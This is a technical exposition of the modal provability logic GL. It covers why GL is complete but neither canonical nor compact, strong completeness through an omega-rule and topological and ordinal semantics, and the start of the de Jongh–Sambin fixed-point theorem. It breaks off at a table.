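If L does not prove A, then ¬A is consistent with L, so some world in the canonical model contains ¬A, and A is false there. The canonical model therefore refutes every non-theorem of L. To conclude from this that L is complete, we also need the canonical frame to be a frame for L, meaning that every theorem of L is valid on it. Logics with this property are called canonical, and every canonical logic is complete.

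This last check is easy for K4 and S4. K4 is K with the axiom □A → □□A, which is valid on exactly the transitive frames. Suppose that x sees y and y sees z in the canonical frame of K4. If x contains □A, it also contains □□A, so y contains □A and z contains A. Hence x sees z, the frame is transitive, and K4 is complete. S4 adds the reflection axiom □A → A. Every world of its canonical frame that contains □A therefore contains A, so every world sees itself, as the reflection axiom requires. Kuznetsov shows that we can check axioms one at a time, because combining two canonical logics always gives a canonical logic.

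### Truth in the model and validity on the frame

The check is necessary because validity on a frame requires truth under every valuation, while the canonical model has only one. For any L, the theorems of L are true at every world of the canonical model because every world contains them, but they might fail on the same frame under another valuation.

A theorem of L can fail on the canonical frame only if some letter is true at a set of worlds that no formula defines. Suppose instead that for each letter p there is a formula B such that p is true at exactly the worlds that contain B. Then a formula is true at a world under this valuation exactly when the formula we get by replacing each letter with its B is true there in the canonical model. If the original formula is a theorem, so is the new one, and both are therefore true at every world.

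This also means that only infinite parts of the frame can make a theorem of the logic invalid. In any finite set of worlds, each world satisfies a formula that is false at all the others, so for every subset there is a formula that is true at exactly those worlds in the set. Goldblatt and colleagues use this standard fact to show that if a finite set of worlds in a canonical frame sees no worlds outside itself, the theorems of the logic are valid on that set.

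Logicians sometimes avoid the problem by restricting the valuations. A general frame is a frame with a fixed family of sets of worlds, and the set of worlds where a letter is true must belong to that family. If we give a logic's canonical frame the family of sets that formulas define in the canonical model, the resulting general frame validates the logic. As Icard remarks, this yields a very abstract completeness theorem for any modal logic, but describing what such frames look like is harder.

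### Two proofs that a world sees itself

GL proves □A → □□A, so its canonical frame is transitive, like K4's. But a frame for GL must also be conversely well-founded, and the canonical frame is not, because some of its worlds are accessible from themselves.

Kuznetsov finds such a world in arithmetic. For any arithmetical reading, let x be the set of modal formulas true under it. For every A, x contains exactly one of A and ¬A. It contains all the theorems of GL, since PA proves their readings and PA is sound. It is consistent, because any finite conjunction of its formulas is true, so GL cannot refute it. If x contains □A, then PA proves the reading of A. Since PA is sound, that reading is true, so x contains A. Therefore x sees itself.

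There are many worlds like this. A reading that translates p as 0 = 0 gives a different world from one that translates p as 0 = 1, and both worlds see themselves.

By definition, a world sees itself if it contains A whenever it contains □A. Since worlds are maximal consistent sets, this is the same as containing every reflection formula □A → A. So the self-seeing worlds are exactly the maximal consistent sets that include GLS, Solovay's logic of the true modal principles. GL proves □A → A only if it already proves A, but a self-seeing world exists as long as GL does not refute any finite collection of reflection formulas.

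A second proof doesn't mention arithmetical truth. Take n reflection formulas □A₁ → A₁, ..., □Aₙ → Aₙ and a chain of n + 1 worlds, each of which sees all the lower ones, and choose any valuation. If □Aᵢ → Aᵢ is false at a world k, then □Aᵢ is true at k and Aᵢ is false there. Since k sees every world below it, Aᵢ is true at those worlds, and so is the reflection formula. Every world above k sees k, so □Aᵢ is false there and the reflection formula is again true. So each formula is false at no more than one world. Since there are n + 1 worlds and only n formulas, all the formulas are true together at some world.

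The chain is a frame for GL, so the conjunction of these n formulas is consistent with GL. Since n was arbitrary, the set of all reflection formulas is also consistent with GL. A maximal consistent set that includes them all is accessible from itself in the canonical frame.

We cannot shorten the chain in general. The formula □⊥ → ⊥ fails at world 0, □□⊥ → □⊥ fails at world 1, and so on. The first n formulas of this series therefore rule out worlds 0 to n − 1. Every finite part of the series is true at some world on the infinite chain, but the whole series is not true at any of them.

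Let x be a world of the canonical frame that sees itself, and make p false at x and true at every other world. Then the Löb axiom fails at x, just as it does on a frame with a single world that sees itself. The other worlds don't change this, because □p → p is true at all of them. GL is therefore not canonical.

In the canonical model itself, every instance of the Löb axiom is true at x. So no formula belongs to every world except x, because such a formula would behave exactly as p does under the new valuation. Non-canonicity also follows from the failure of compactness, since every canonical logic is strongly complete and GL is not.

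### The canonical frame for closed formulas

The full canonical frame of GL is hard to picture, but we can list the worlds if we restrict the language to closed formulas. This is possible because GL proves exactly the closed formulas that are valid on the chain 0, 1, 2, ..., and the truth value of every closed formula is eventually constant along that chain.

For each number n, let Tₙ be the set of closed formulas true at world n. Let T be the set of closed formulas true from some world on. Each Tₙ is maximal consistent. T is consistent because any finitely many of its members are all true at some high enough world, and it is maximal because every closed formula is either true from some world on or false from some world on.

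The sets Tₖ and T are the only maximal consistent sets of closed formulas. Let x be any such set. If x contains □ⁿ⊥ for some n, let k + 1 be the smallest such n. Then x contains □ᵏ⁺¹⊥ and ¬□ᵏ⊥, which are both true only at world k. If A is true at world k, these two formulas therefore imply A at every world of the chain. GL proves that implication, so x contains A. Hence x is Tₖ. Otherwise, x contains ¬□ⁿ⊥ for every n. If A is true from world n on, GL proves ¬□ⁿ⊥ → A, so x contains A. Hence x is T.

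We can now work out which worlds see which.

- Tₙ sees Tₘ if m is smaller than n, because a formula □A that is true at world n makes A true at world m.
- Tₙ sees no other worlds. It contains □ⁿ⁺¹⊥, so every world it sees must contain □ⁿ⊥, but T and the sets Tₘ with m ≥ n do not.
- T sees every world. If □A belongs to T, it is true at arbitrarily high worlds of the chain. Then A is true on the whole chain, so A belongs to every Tₙ and also to T.

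The canonical frame for closed formulas is therefore the chain with one limit world, which sees every number and itself. Both earlier proofs lead to this world. A closed formula has the same meaning under every arithmetical reading. Its truth value is the value it eventually takes on the chain, so T is the set of true closed formulas. T is also the only maximal consistent set of closed formulas that contains all the closed reflection formulas.

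If p is false only at the limit world, the Löb axiom fails there, by the argument above. But a closed formula that is false at the limit world is also false at every number from some point on. Let A be such a formula, and let m be the first number where it is false. A is true at all smaller numbers, so □A is true at m, and □A → A is false at m. The limit world sees m, so □(□A → A) is false at the limit world, and the Löb axiom for A is true there.

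If we remove the arrow from the limit world to itself, that world sees only the numbers. *A Non-Compact Deduction Rule for the Logic of Provability* (Tanaka 2020) uses this frame for a different purpose. Each world still satisfies the same closed formulas, but the frame is now transitive and conversely well-founded, so the Löb axiom is valid on it. Closed formulas therefore do not determine whether the limit world sees itself. The canonical frame includes this arrow because, by definition, it has every arrow that the formulas do not rule out.

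Icard found the same pattern in GLP, a logic with infinitely many boxes for stronger and stronger notions of provability. Ignatiev's frame, the best known for the closed formulas of GLP, has too few worlds and arrows to be canonical. When Icard adds the missing limit worlds and then the missing arrows, some worlds have arrows to themselves.

The possibilities are harder to survey for formulas with letters. Boolos gave normal forms for the closed formulas and showed that his method does not carry over to formulas with letters. In *Free Algebras for Gödel-Löb Provability Logic*, van Gool constructs normal forms for formulas with any finite number of letters, and points out that some authors have wrongly taken Boolos's result to mean that there are none.

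### Completeness by a changed relation

Removing every world's arrow to itself from the full canonical frame does not turn it into a frame for GL, although deleting one arrow was enough in the closed case.

Let p be true at the even numbers in the chain, and let all other letters be false everywhere. By the same induction as for closed formulas, the truth value of each formula depends, from some world on, only on whether the number is even or odd. Let x be the set of formulas true at all sufficiently large even numbers, and let y be the corresponding set for odd numbers. Both are maximal consistent. If either contains □A, then □A is true at arbitrarily high worlds, so A is true on the whole chain and belongs to both sets. So x and y each see themselves and each other. Deleting only the arrows from worlds to themselves leaves an infinite path back and forth between x and y, and the relation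 is no longer transitive.

A better repair changes the relation for all pairs of worlds and uses only finitely many formulas at a time. Tanaka notes that most completeness proofs for GL change the canonical relation. The following version is enough to prove Segerberg's theorem.

Suppose that GL does not prove A, and let S be the set of subformulas of A. A world is now a consistent set that contains exactly one of B and ¬B for each B in S, and nothing else. If A has s subformulas, there are at most 2ˢ worlds. We let w see v if two conditions hold:

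- for every □B in w, v contains both B and □B;
- v contains at least one formula □C from S that w does not contain.

The first condition ensures that if □A is in a world, A is in every world accessible from it, as in the canonical frame of K4. The second condition is new and makes the relation irreflexive. The relation is also transitive, because each world's boxed formulas are in every world accessible from it. Every step adds at least one boxed formula, so no path has more steps than S has boxed formulas. The frame is therefore a finite frame for GL.

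We again make a letter true at exactly the worlds that contain it, and we must still prove that the same holds for every formula in S. The connectives are straightforward, and if w contains □B, the first condition ensures that □B is true at w. The difficult case is when w contains ¬□B, because we then need a world v that w sees and that contains ¬B.

Let □C₁, ..., □Cₖ be all the boxed formulas in w. We look for a v that contains C₁, □C₁, ..., Cₖ, □Cₖ, together with ¬B and □B. Including □B satisfies the second condition, because w does not contain it. Suppose that this set were inconsistent. Then GL would prove each of these lines:

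1. (C₁ ∧ □C₁ ∧ ... ∧ Cₖ ∧ □Cₖ) → (□B → B), by the supposition.
2. □(C₁ ∧ □C₁ ∧ ... ∧ Cₖ ∧ □Cₖ) → □(□B → B), from line 1 by necessitation and distribution.
3. (□C₁ ∧ ... ∧ □Cₖ) → □(□B → B), from line 2, because each □Cᵢ implies □□Cᵢ.
4. □(□B → B) → □B, the Löb axiom.
5. (□C₁ ∧ ... ∧ □Cₖ) → □B, from lines 3 and 4.

But w contains □C₁, ..., □Cₖ and ¬□B, so by line 5 w would be inconsistent. The set is therefore consistent, and we can extend it to a world v by adding, for each remaining formula of S, either the formula or its negation. Then v is accessible from w, and B is false at v.

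Line 4 is the step that separates GL from K4. In K4, we can show that w is compatible with some v that contains ¬B and meets the first condition. But we cannot also require v to contain □B, and without □B, v may contain nothing new.

Since GL does not prove A, some world contains ¬A, and A is false there. So GL is complete, and every non-theorem has a finite countermodel. We can turn the countermodel into a tree whose worlds are the finite paths starting at the world where A is false. The worlds accessible from a path are its longer continuations, and a formula is true at a path exactly if it was true at the world where the path ends.

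A small example shows how the second condition stops a world from seeing itself. Let A be ¬□¬□⊥, which means that PA does not prove its own consistency. Its boxed subformulas are □⊥ and □¬□⊥, which GL proves equivalent, so there are only two worlds. World a contains both boxed formulas, and world b contains neither. World a corresponds to world 0 of the chain, and A is false there. World b stands for all the other numbers and the limit world, since these agree on the subformulas of A. Under the first condition alone, b would see itself, because the condition holds trivially for a world with no boxed formulas. With the second condition, b sees only a.

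One can also keep the canonical relation and select the worlds more carefully. The argument with the Löb axiom also works in the full canonical frame, where it shows that a world containing ¬□B always sees one that contains both □B and ¬B and therefore cannot see itself. *Provability and interpretability logics with restricted realizations* uses sets of this kind to extract finite frames from the canonical model of a related logic, GL.4.

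Tanaka selects worlds by their height instead, keeping the maximal consistent sets that contain □ⁿ⊥ for some n. If such a set contains □ⁿ⁺¹⊥, every world accessible from it contains □ⁿ⊥ and is also kept. Formulas therefore keep their truth values at the remaining worlds, and every path from a world that contains □ⁿ⊥ has fewer than n steps. Every non-theorem of GL still fails somewhere, because it fails at a world of some finite countermodel, and the formulas true at that world form one of the sets that Tanaka keeps. For closed formulas, this selection removes the limit world and leaves the chain.

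### Non-canonical and incomplete logics

Canonicity is a stronger condition than completeness, and GL is complete but not canonical. GL is still decidable, and we never need the canonical frame to find a countermodel.

GLP, by contrast, is incomplete. Two of its axioms are [0]A → [1]A and ⟨0⟩A → [1]⟨0⟩A, where ⟨0⟩ abbreviates ¬[0]¬. Icard shows that the relation for [1] is empty on every frame for GLP. Suppose x sees y by this relation. By the first axiom, x also sees y by the relation for [0]. The second axiom then requires every world that x sees by the [1] relation, including y, to see y by the [0] relation. So y sees itself by the [0] relation, which the Löb axiom for [0] forbids. The formula [1]⊥ is therefore valid on every frame for GLP, but GLP does not prove it.

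GL also has an incomplete relative with only one box. Verbrugge (2024), in *Notes to Provability Logic*, mentions that van Benthem showed in 1979 that a weakening of GL is incomplete. Its axioms are those of K and

□◇⊤ → □(□(□p → p) → p),

where ⊤ stands for ¬⊥. On any frame for this logic, □◇⊤ → □⊥ is valid. To see this, suppose that □◇⊤ is true at x and that x sees some y. Make p false only at y. By the axiom, □(□p → p) → p is true at y, so □(□p → p) must be false there. Then y sees a world where □p is true and p is false. That world can only be y, so y sees itself, but this makes □p false at y.

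To show that the logic does not prove □◇⊤ → □⊥, we add a new world to the canonical frame for closed formulas. The new world sees only the limit world, and we allow only valuations that give each letter the same value at the limit world as at all sufficiently large numbers. Under these valuations, □(□p → p) → p is true at the limit world, for the same reason that the Löb axiom held there for closed formulas. The new axiom is therefore true at the new world, and it is also true at all the others. But at the new world, □◇⊤ is true and □⊥ is false. The rules of K remain sound under this restriction on valuations, so □◇⊤ → □⊥ is not a theorem.

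*Modal Degrees, Canonical Approximations and Dynamic Topological Logic* (Vooijs, 2024) proves that GL is not even quasi-canonical. Takapui had defined quasi-canonicity, which is weaker than canonicity but still implies completeness, and had asked whether GL has this property. A positive answer would have improved one of his theorems. Vooijs also points out that authors define canonicity in two ways. Some require the canonical frame to validate the logic for every set of letters, and others only for a countably infinite set. Whether the two definitions are equivalent is a major open problem, but GL is not canonical under either, since the proofs above work for any set of letters.

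### GL among other non-canonical logics

Goldblatt and colleagues credit Kit Fine with the first explicit proof that a logic is not canonical. Fine's example adds Grzegorczyk's axiom, □(□(p → □p) → p) → p, to S4.3, a logic of linear orderings where every world is accessible from itself. On the frames for S4.3, the axiom is valid exactly if every non-empty set of worlds has a maximal element. Kripke had noticed the phenomenon in algebraic form some years earlier, with an axiom of Dummett's that makes a linear ordering discrete.

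None of these conditions can be expressed in first-order logic, where we can quantify over worlds but not over sets of worlds. *A formal proof of modal completeness for provability logic* (2021) notes that the same is true of converse well-foundedness, a condition on GL's frames. Fine proved that if first-order sentences define a class of frames whose logic is L, then L is canonical. Since GL is not canonical, it is not the logic of any such class.

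The McKinsey axiom, □◇p → ◇□p, is another well-known axiom that is not canonical, but for a different reason. It is equivalent to ◇(◇p → □p), which means every world sees a world whose successors all agree about p. Goldblatt and colleagues adapt an argument from the earlier proof that the axiom is not canonical. Suppose each successor of a world r sees infinitely many worlds, and at least as many as r has successors. Then we can choose two worlds that each successor sees, without choosing the same world twice, and make p true at one and false at the other. No successor of r has successors that all agree about p, so the axiom fails at r. This valuation has to split many sets of worlds at once, while for GL it was enough to make p false at a single world.

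Fine also asked whether the converse of his theorem holds, that is, whether every canonical logic is the logic of some first-order class of frames. Goldblatt and colleagues showed that it does not, by giving a continuum of counterexamples. Their logics have a second box, which divides each frame into separate clusters. The axioms require, roughly, that any n reflection formulas hold together at some world in every large enough cluster. As in the second proof above, it follows that all the reflection formulas are jointly consistent, so every infinite cluster of the canonical frame has a world that sees itself. Such a world satisfies all reflection formulas under every valuation, which makes the axioms valid on its cluster. These logics are therefore canonical, whereas in GL a world that sees itself prevents canonicity.

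## Why GL is not compact, and what restores strong completeness

Completeness concerns single formulas, but we can also ask what follows from a set of premises. The set may be infinite, for example if it describes one program's play against infinitely many opponents. Although GL is complete, some conclusions that follow from infinitely many premises have no derivation. This gives another proof that GL is not canonical, without using worlds that see themselves.

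### Derivations and consequences

A formula A is derivable from a set of premises Δ if we can reach it from members of Δ and theorems of GL by modus ponens. Necessitation applies only to theorems. A derivation is a finite list, so it uses only finitely many premises, and A is derivable from Δ exactly when GL proves C₁ ∧ ... ∧ Cₖ → A for some C₁, ..., Cₖ in Δ.

A formula A follows semantically from a set of formulas Δ if A is true at every world of every model on a frame for GL where all of Δ is true. This definition allows A to depend on infinitely many premises.

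A logic is strongly complete if every formula A that follows semantically from a set of premises Δ is also derivable from Δ. For finite sets this is ordinary completeness, because we can join the premises into one conjunction. An equivalent condition that is easier to work with is that every consistent set is satisfiable, meaning that all its formulas are true together at some world of a model on a frame for the logic. The conditions are equivalent because A is not derivable from Δ exactly when Δ together with ¬A is consistent.

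A logic is compact if a set of formulas is satisfiable on the logic's frames whenever every finite subset is. In GL, as in any logic with finite proofs, a set is consistent whenever all its finite subsets are. Compactness is the corresponding claim about models, and it can fail even when derivations are finite.

### A consistent set without a model

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard counterexample. Let Γ contain ◇p₀ and, for every n, the formula □(pₙ → ◇pₙ₊₁):

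◇p₀, □(p₀ → ◇p₁), □(p₁ → ◇p₂), □(p₂ → ◇p₃), ...

Any finite part of Γ uses only the implications with n < N, for some N. The chain satisfies this part if pᵢ is true only at world N − i, for i from 0 to N. World N + 1 sees world N, where p₀ is true, so ◇p₀ is true at N + 1. If i < N, the one world where pᵢ is true sees the next world down, where pᵢ₊₁ is true. So pᵢ → ◇pᵢ₊₁ is true everywhere, and world N + 1 satisfies the finite part. This model fails at the next formula, □(p_N → ◇p_N₊₁), because p_N is true at world 0, which sees nothing. A longer chain can satisfy that formula, but it fails at the one after it.

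Suppose that a world w on a frame for GL satisfies all of Γ. Since ◇p₀ is true at w, w sees a world v₀ where p₀ is true. By the first implication, v₀ sees a world v₁ where p₁ is true. The frame is transitive, so w also sees v₁. The second implication therefore applies at v₁, so v₁ sees a world v₂ where p₂ is true. Continuing in this way gives an infinite sequence v₀, v₁, v₂, ... in which each world sees the next. A frame for GL has no such sequence, so Γ is not satisfiable.

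Every finite subset of Γ has a model and is therefore consistent, so Γ is consistent too. GL therefore does not derive ⊥ from Γ, even though ⊥ follows semantically from it. According to Verbrugge, Ian Shillito proved in 2023 that almost the same example works for intuitionistic provability logic, with ¬□¬ in place of ◇.

### How compactness relates to canonicity

Suppose that a logic L is canonical and that a set of formulas Δ is consistent with L. Then all of Δ is true at some world of the canonical model, and the canonical frame is a frame for L. So every set consistent with L is satisfiable on a frame for L, which means that L is strongly complete.

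Suppose next that L is strongly complete and that every finite part of Δ is satisfiable on frames for L. Then every finite part is consistent with L, because L's theorems are true at every world of these frames. So Δ is consistent, and by strong completeness it is satisfiable, which shows that L is compact.

Since GL is not compact, it is neither strongly complete nor canonical.

If a logic is complete, every finite part of a consistent set is satisfiable, and compactness extends this to the whole set, which makes the logic strongly complete. GL is complete, so its failures of compactness and strong completeness amount to the same thing. An incomplete logic, however, can have compact frames without being strongly complete, and van Benthem's weakening of GL is an example. Every frame for this logic validates □◇⊤ → □⊥. Conversely, every frame that validates this formula also validates van Benthem's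 axiom, □◇⊤ → □(□(□p → p) → p), because □⊥ implies every formula that starts with a box. The logic therefore has the same frames as K with the axiom □◇⊤ → □⊥. That axiom has no propositional letters, so its truth in the canonical model does not depend on the valuation, and it is valid on the canonical frame. K with this axiom is therefore canonical, and the frames it shares with van Benthem's logic are compact.

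Canonicity implies strong completeness, but the same argument does not prove the converse. Strong completeness requires only that each consistent set of formulas have a model on some frame for the logic, which need not be the canonical frame. For example, if we delete the limit world's arrow to itself from the canonical frame for closed formulas, we get a frame for GL that still satisfies every consistent set of closed formulas.

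### Two sets that only look like counterexamples

Let the limit world now be one that sees every number on the chain but not itself.

The formula ◇ⁿ⊤ is true at a world exactly if a path of n steps starts there, so on the chain it is true from world n on. Any finite set of these formulas is therefore true at some number, but no number satisfies all of them. No world in a finite GL frame does either, since a path in such a frame never visits a world twice. If we allowed only finite frames, the set of all these formulas would therefore refute compactness. The limit world does satisfy the whole set. A path from there goes first to some number k and then has at most k further steps, so every path ends, although their lengths have no common bound. Γ requires a single path that never ends, so the limit world does not satisfy it.

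The set of all reflection formulas □A → A is enough to show that GL is not canonical, because a world of the canonical frame that contains them all sees itself. The set does not show that GL is not compact, because the limit world can satisfy every formula in it without seeing itself. Suppose every letter is false at every world. Each formula then has the same truth values as the closed formula we get by replacing its letters with ⊥, and a closed formula has the same truth value at the limit world as at all sufficiently large numbers. So if □A is true at the limit world, A is true at every number and therefore at the limit world too.

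### A rule with infinitely many premises

One way to restore strong completeness is to allow infinite derivations. Tanaka (2018), in *A cut-free proof system for a predicate extension of the logic of provability*, introduced the following rule:

From A → ◇ⁿ⊤ for every n, infer ¬A.

Tanaka wanted to add quantifiers to GL. The smallest predicate logic that extends GL is incomplete for every class of frames, but Tanaka's system is complete for the transitive frames in which each world has a finite bound on the length of paths starting there. *An ω-Rule for the Logic of Provability and Its Models* (Sasaki and Tanaka, 2021) examines the propositional version, which adds the ω-rule to K4 and drops the Löb axiom.

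The rule replaces the axiom because K4 can prove the Löb axiom under the assumption that paths are short. For every n, it proves

(□ⁿ⊥ ∧ □(□p → p)) → □p.

For n = 0 the formula is trivial, because one of its assumptions is ⊥. Suppose that K4 proves the formula for n. Adding □p → p to its assumptions gives p. By necessitation and distribution, □ⁿ⁺¹⊥, □□(□p → p) and □(□p → p) then together imply □p. K4 derives the second assumption from the third, so we can drop the second and obtain the formula for n + 1. Now let A be the negation of the Löb axiom. A therefore implies ¬□ⁿ⊥, which is ◇ⁿ⊤, for every n. The new rule gives ¬A, and so the Löb axiom.

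The rule adds no theorems to GL. If GL does not prove ¬A, then A is true at some world in a finite tree. If the tree has N worlds, ◇ᴺ⊤ is false at that world, so A → ◇ᴺ⊤ is not a theorem and the rule does not apply.

The rule does add consequences if we also allow it in derivations from premises. The first n formulas of Γ imply ◇ⁿ⊤, so Γ implies ◇ⁿ⊤ for every n. We can then apply the rule with ⊤ for A to derive ⊥ from Γ, so Γ, which has no model, is now inconsistent.

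This works in general for frames with bounded paths. Suppose ⊥ cannot be derived from Δ in the extended system. Then for some n, ◇ⁿ⊤ cannot be derived from Δ, since otherwise the rule would give ⊥. So Δ together with □ⁿ⊥ is consistent in the ordinary sense, and we can extend it to a maximal consistent set, which is one of the worlds that Tanaka's selection keeps from the canonical frame. Δ therefore has a model in which the paths from each world have bounded length.

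The new rule restores strong completeness, but for a narrower class of frames. The set of all formulas ◇ⁿ⊤ is inconsistent under the rule, although the limit world of a GL frame satisfies every formula in the set.

Sasaki and Tanaka compare the frame classes by distinguishing two ways for a rule to be valid on a frame. A rule is strongly valid if, under every valuation, its conclusion is true at each world where all its premises are true. It is weakly valid if its conclusion is valid on the frame whenever all its premises are. Necessitation, for example, is weakly valid on every frame but not always strongly valid. The new rule is strongly valid on exactly the transitive frames with bounded paths. It is weakly valid on those and some other frames, but not on every frame for GL.

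- **The chain with the limit world.** The rule is not strongly valid here, since the limit world satisfies every ◇ⁿ⊤. But it is weakly valid. Suppose that A → ◇ⁿ⊤ is valid for every n. Then A is false at every number under every valuation. If A were true at the limit world under some valuation, we could pick a large number n and change the letters at n to match the limit world. Sasaki and Tanaka show that A would then be true at n. The reason is that a boxed formula □B is false at the limit world only if B is false at some number k, and every n above k sees k.
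- **A root with branches of every finite length.** This is a frame for GL, because every path ends. Let A be the negation of an axiom for linear frames, such as the one that defines GL.3. The axiom is true at every world on the branches, so A can be true only at the root. Since paths of every finite length start at the root, A → ◇ⁿ⊤ is valid for every n. But ¬A is not valid, because the branches do not see one another. So the rule is not even weakly valid.

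Every theorem of Sasaki and Tanaka's system is valid on all frames for GL, but the second example shows that we cannot prove this in the usual way, by checking that each rule preserves validity on each frame.

### Limit points instead of accessible worlds

The other approach is to keep GL's finite derivations and change the models. Mojtahedi and Sierra Miranda prove that GL is strongly complete for their provability models, where each world has its own logic. Leo Esakia's older solution, from 1981, uses topology.

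A topological space is a set of points with a family of subsets, called open sets, that includes the empty set and the whole space and is closed under arbitrary unions and finite intersections. An open set that contains a point x is a neighbourhood of x. A point x is a limit point of a set S if every neighbourhood of x contains a point of S other than x. In topological semantics, ◇A is true at the limit points of the set where A is true. So □A is true at x if A is true at every point of some neighbourhood of x, except perhaps at x itself.

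*Strong Completeness of Provability Logic for Ordinal Spaces* (Aguilera and Fernández-Duque, 2015) explains that frames for GL are a special case of topological spaces. A set of worlds is open if it contains every world accessible from any of its members. The smallest neighbourhood of w then consists of w and the worlds accessible from it, and □ and ◇ have their usual meaning.

The Löb axiom is valid on exactly the scattered spaces, where every non-empty set S has an isolated point, meaning a member that is not a limit point of S. The axiom is equivalent to ◇A → ◇(A ∧ ¬◇A), which means that every limit point of a set S is also a limit point of the set of isolated points of S. If some non-empty set has no isolated points, making A true exactly on that set refutes the axiom. Conversely, suppose that the space is scattered, x is a limit point of S, and U is a neighbourhood of x. Then the set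 (S ∩ U) ∪ {x} has an isolated point, which cannot be x because x is a limit point of S. This point lies in U and is isolated in S, as the axiom requires.

On a frame, all the boxed formulas true at w refer to the same set of accessible worlds. In a topological space, each boxed formula can use its own neighbourhood, and the intersection of infinitely many neighbourhoods need not be a neighbourhood. This makes it possible to satisfy Γ. Let a tree have a root with branches 0, 1, 2, ..., where branch n is a chain with worlds n, n − 1, ..., 0, and let pᵢ be true at world n − i of branch n for every i up to n. The neighbourhoods of the root are the sets that contain the root and all but finitely many whole branches. Elsewhere the topology is that of the frame. Since p₀ is true at the top of every branch, ◇p₀ is true at the root. The implication pᵢ → ◇pᵢ₊₁ fails only on branch i, where pᵢ is true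 at the end world. Removing that branch still leaves a neighbourhood of the root, so □(pᵢ → ◇pᵢ₊₁) is true there for every i. Under ordinary possible-world semantics, all these boxed formulas would be false at the root of the same tree.

Aguilera and Fernández-Duque call such spaces ω-bouquets and prove that GL is strongly complete for them if the language has countably many letters. Let Δ be a maximal consistent set. If Δ contains □ⁿ⊥ for some n, an ordinary frame is enough. Otherwise, list the formulas B with □B in Δ, and list the formulas C with ◇C in Δ so that each C appears infinitely often. By Segerberg's theorem, for each i there is a finite tree whose root satisfies the i-th C and, for each of the first i formulas B, both B and □B. Join all these trees under a new root, and make a letter true there exactly when it is in Δ. Each B is true throughout all but finitely many trees, and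 each C is true at the root of infinitely many, so the new root satisfies Δ.

Aguilera and Fernández-Duque then replace the class of bouquets with a single space of ordinals, which extend the natural numbers: 0, 1, 2, ..., then ω, ω + 1, ..., and later ω·2, ω², ω³ and ω^ω. In the interval topology, ◇A is true at an ordinal α if A is true at smaller ordinals arbitrarily close to α. The first ordinal that satisfies ◇⊤ is ω, and the first that satisfies ◇ⁿ⊤ is ωⁿ. Abashidze and Blass had shown independently that GL is complete for the space of all ordinals below ω^ω and for every longer one. Aguilera and Fernández-Duque prove that GL is strongly complete for every space longer than ω^ω. Strong completeness fails for the space below ω^ω because each of its points satisfies ◇ⁿ⊤ for only finitely many n. The point ω^ω satisfies all of these formulas, so adding it is enough.

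### The limits of the topological repair

Golshani, Stepanov and Zoghifard (2026), in *Strong Completeness of Provability Logic for Uncountable Languages*, note that GL is not strongly complete for any scattered space where every intersection of countably many open sets is open. The reason is that no point of such a space can satisfy Γ. If a point x did, all the implications pₙ → ◇pₙ₊₁ would hold throughout one neighbourhood of x, except perhaps at x. The set containing x and every point of this neighbourhood where some pₙ is true would then have no isolated points, so the space would not be scattered. On a frame every intersection of open sets is open, so this argument also covers the original failure on frames.

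Whether ordinal spaces restore strong completeness also depends on the size of the language. Consider an uncountable version of Γ, with ◇pᵢ for every index i and □(pᵢ → ◇pⱼ) whenever i < j. Golshani and colleagues prove that no ordinal space satisfies this set if there are more letters than real numbers. Suppose that α satisfies it and that a countable sequence α₀ < α₁ < ... approaches α. For each pair i < j, let n be the first number such that pᵢ → ◇pⱼ is true everywhere between αₙ and α. With so many indices, the Erdős–Rado theorem gives an uncountable set of them whose pairs all have the same n. The implications between their letters therefore all hold on one interval, where we can step down from an ordinal at which the first letter is true to a smaller one at which the second is true, and so on forever. This is impossible because every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite. If no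 countable sequence approaches α, any countably many intervals ending at α contain a common one, and the same contradiction follows.

For smaller uncountable languages, the answer depends partly on set theory. *Strong Completeness of Provability Logic for Languages of size at most continuum* (Golshani and Zoghifard, 2026) shows that ordinal spaces longer than ω^ω still suffice for ℵ₁ letters, where ℵ₁ is the smallest uncountable cardinal. For ℵ₂, the next cardinal, the usual axioms of set theory do not decide whether they suffice. The axioms are consistent with the uncountable version of Γ with ℵ₂ letters having no ordinal model, even if there are more than ℵ₂ real numbers. But under a form of Martin's axiom, GL is strongly complete on these spaces for every language with fewer letters than there are real numbers. Golshani and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the space grow with the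 language. For any infinite λ, GL with λ letters is strongly complete for their λ-bouquets, which have λ branches at the root.

Topological semantics does not restore strong completeness for ordinary derivations if the premises must be true at every point, not just at one. Suppose the premises □pᵢ₊₁ → pᵢ, for every i, are true everywhere on a scattered space. Then p₀ is also true everywhere. If it were not, the set of points where some pᵢ is false would be nonempty. Each point where pᵢ is false is a limit point of those where pᵢ₊₁ is false, so this set would have no isolated point, which is impossible in a scattered space. But an ordinary derivation uses only finitely many of the premises, and these can all be true throughout the chain while p₀ is false somewhere. *(Non-)well-founded derivations in the provability logic GLP* (2025) gives this example for GLP with ordinary proofs. A derivation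 that could run back forever would reach p₀ from □p₁, □p₁ from p₁ by necessitation, p₁ from □p₂, and so on without a first line.

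## Fixed points: solving self-referential sentences

The diagonal lemma produces sentences that satisfy self-referential equivalences, such as G ↔ ¬□G for Gödel's sentence and H ↔ □H for Henkin's. In GL we can treat these as equations, p ↔ ¬□p and p ↔ □p, and look for a formula without p that solves each one. Each equation has exactly one solution because GL's frames have no infinite paths, which is also why GL is not compact.

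A letter p is modalized in a formula A(p) if every occurrence of p lies inside a box. For example, p is modalized in ¬□p and in □(p → q), but not in p ∧ □p. The fixed-point theorem states that if p is modalized in A(p), there is a formula B, containing only the other letters of A(p), such that GL proves B ↔ A(B). Such a B is a fixed point of A(p), and any two are provably equivalent in GL.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved the theorem in 1975. Sources differ on who proved uniqueness. *Fixed points in abstract provability structures* (Kumasaka and Kurahashi, 2026) names Claudio Bernardi, while *Constructive Modalities with Provability Smack* (2017) lists Bernardi, Sambin and de Jongh as independent discoverers. Smorynski, in the 2012 mailing-list message *speaking of provability logic*, recalls hearing of it from de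 Jongh as joint work with Löb.

### Computing a solution on the chain

On the chain, where each world sees exactly the worlds with smaller numbers, the equivalence p ↔ ¬□p has only one solution. World 0 sees no worlds, so □p is true there whatever values p has, and p must be false. World 1 sees only world 0, where p is false, so □p is false at world 1 and p must be true. Every higher world also sees world 0, so p is true at those worlds too.

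The same happens for every A(p) in which p is modalized, because the value of A(p) at a world depends only on the values of p at the worlds accessible from it. Van Benthem's *An Abstract Look at the Fixed-Point Theorem for Provability Logic* compares this with recursion in set theory, which defines a function's value at each argument from its values at earlier ones.

Here are the results for four equations.

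| Equation | World 0 | World 1 | Worlds 2, 3, ... | Solution |
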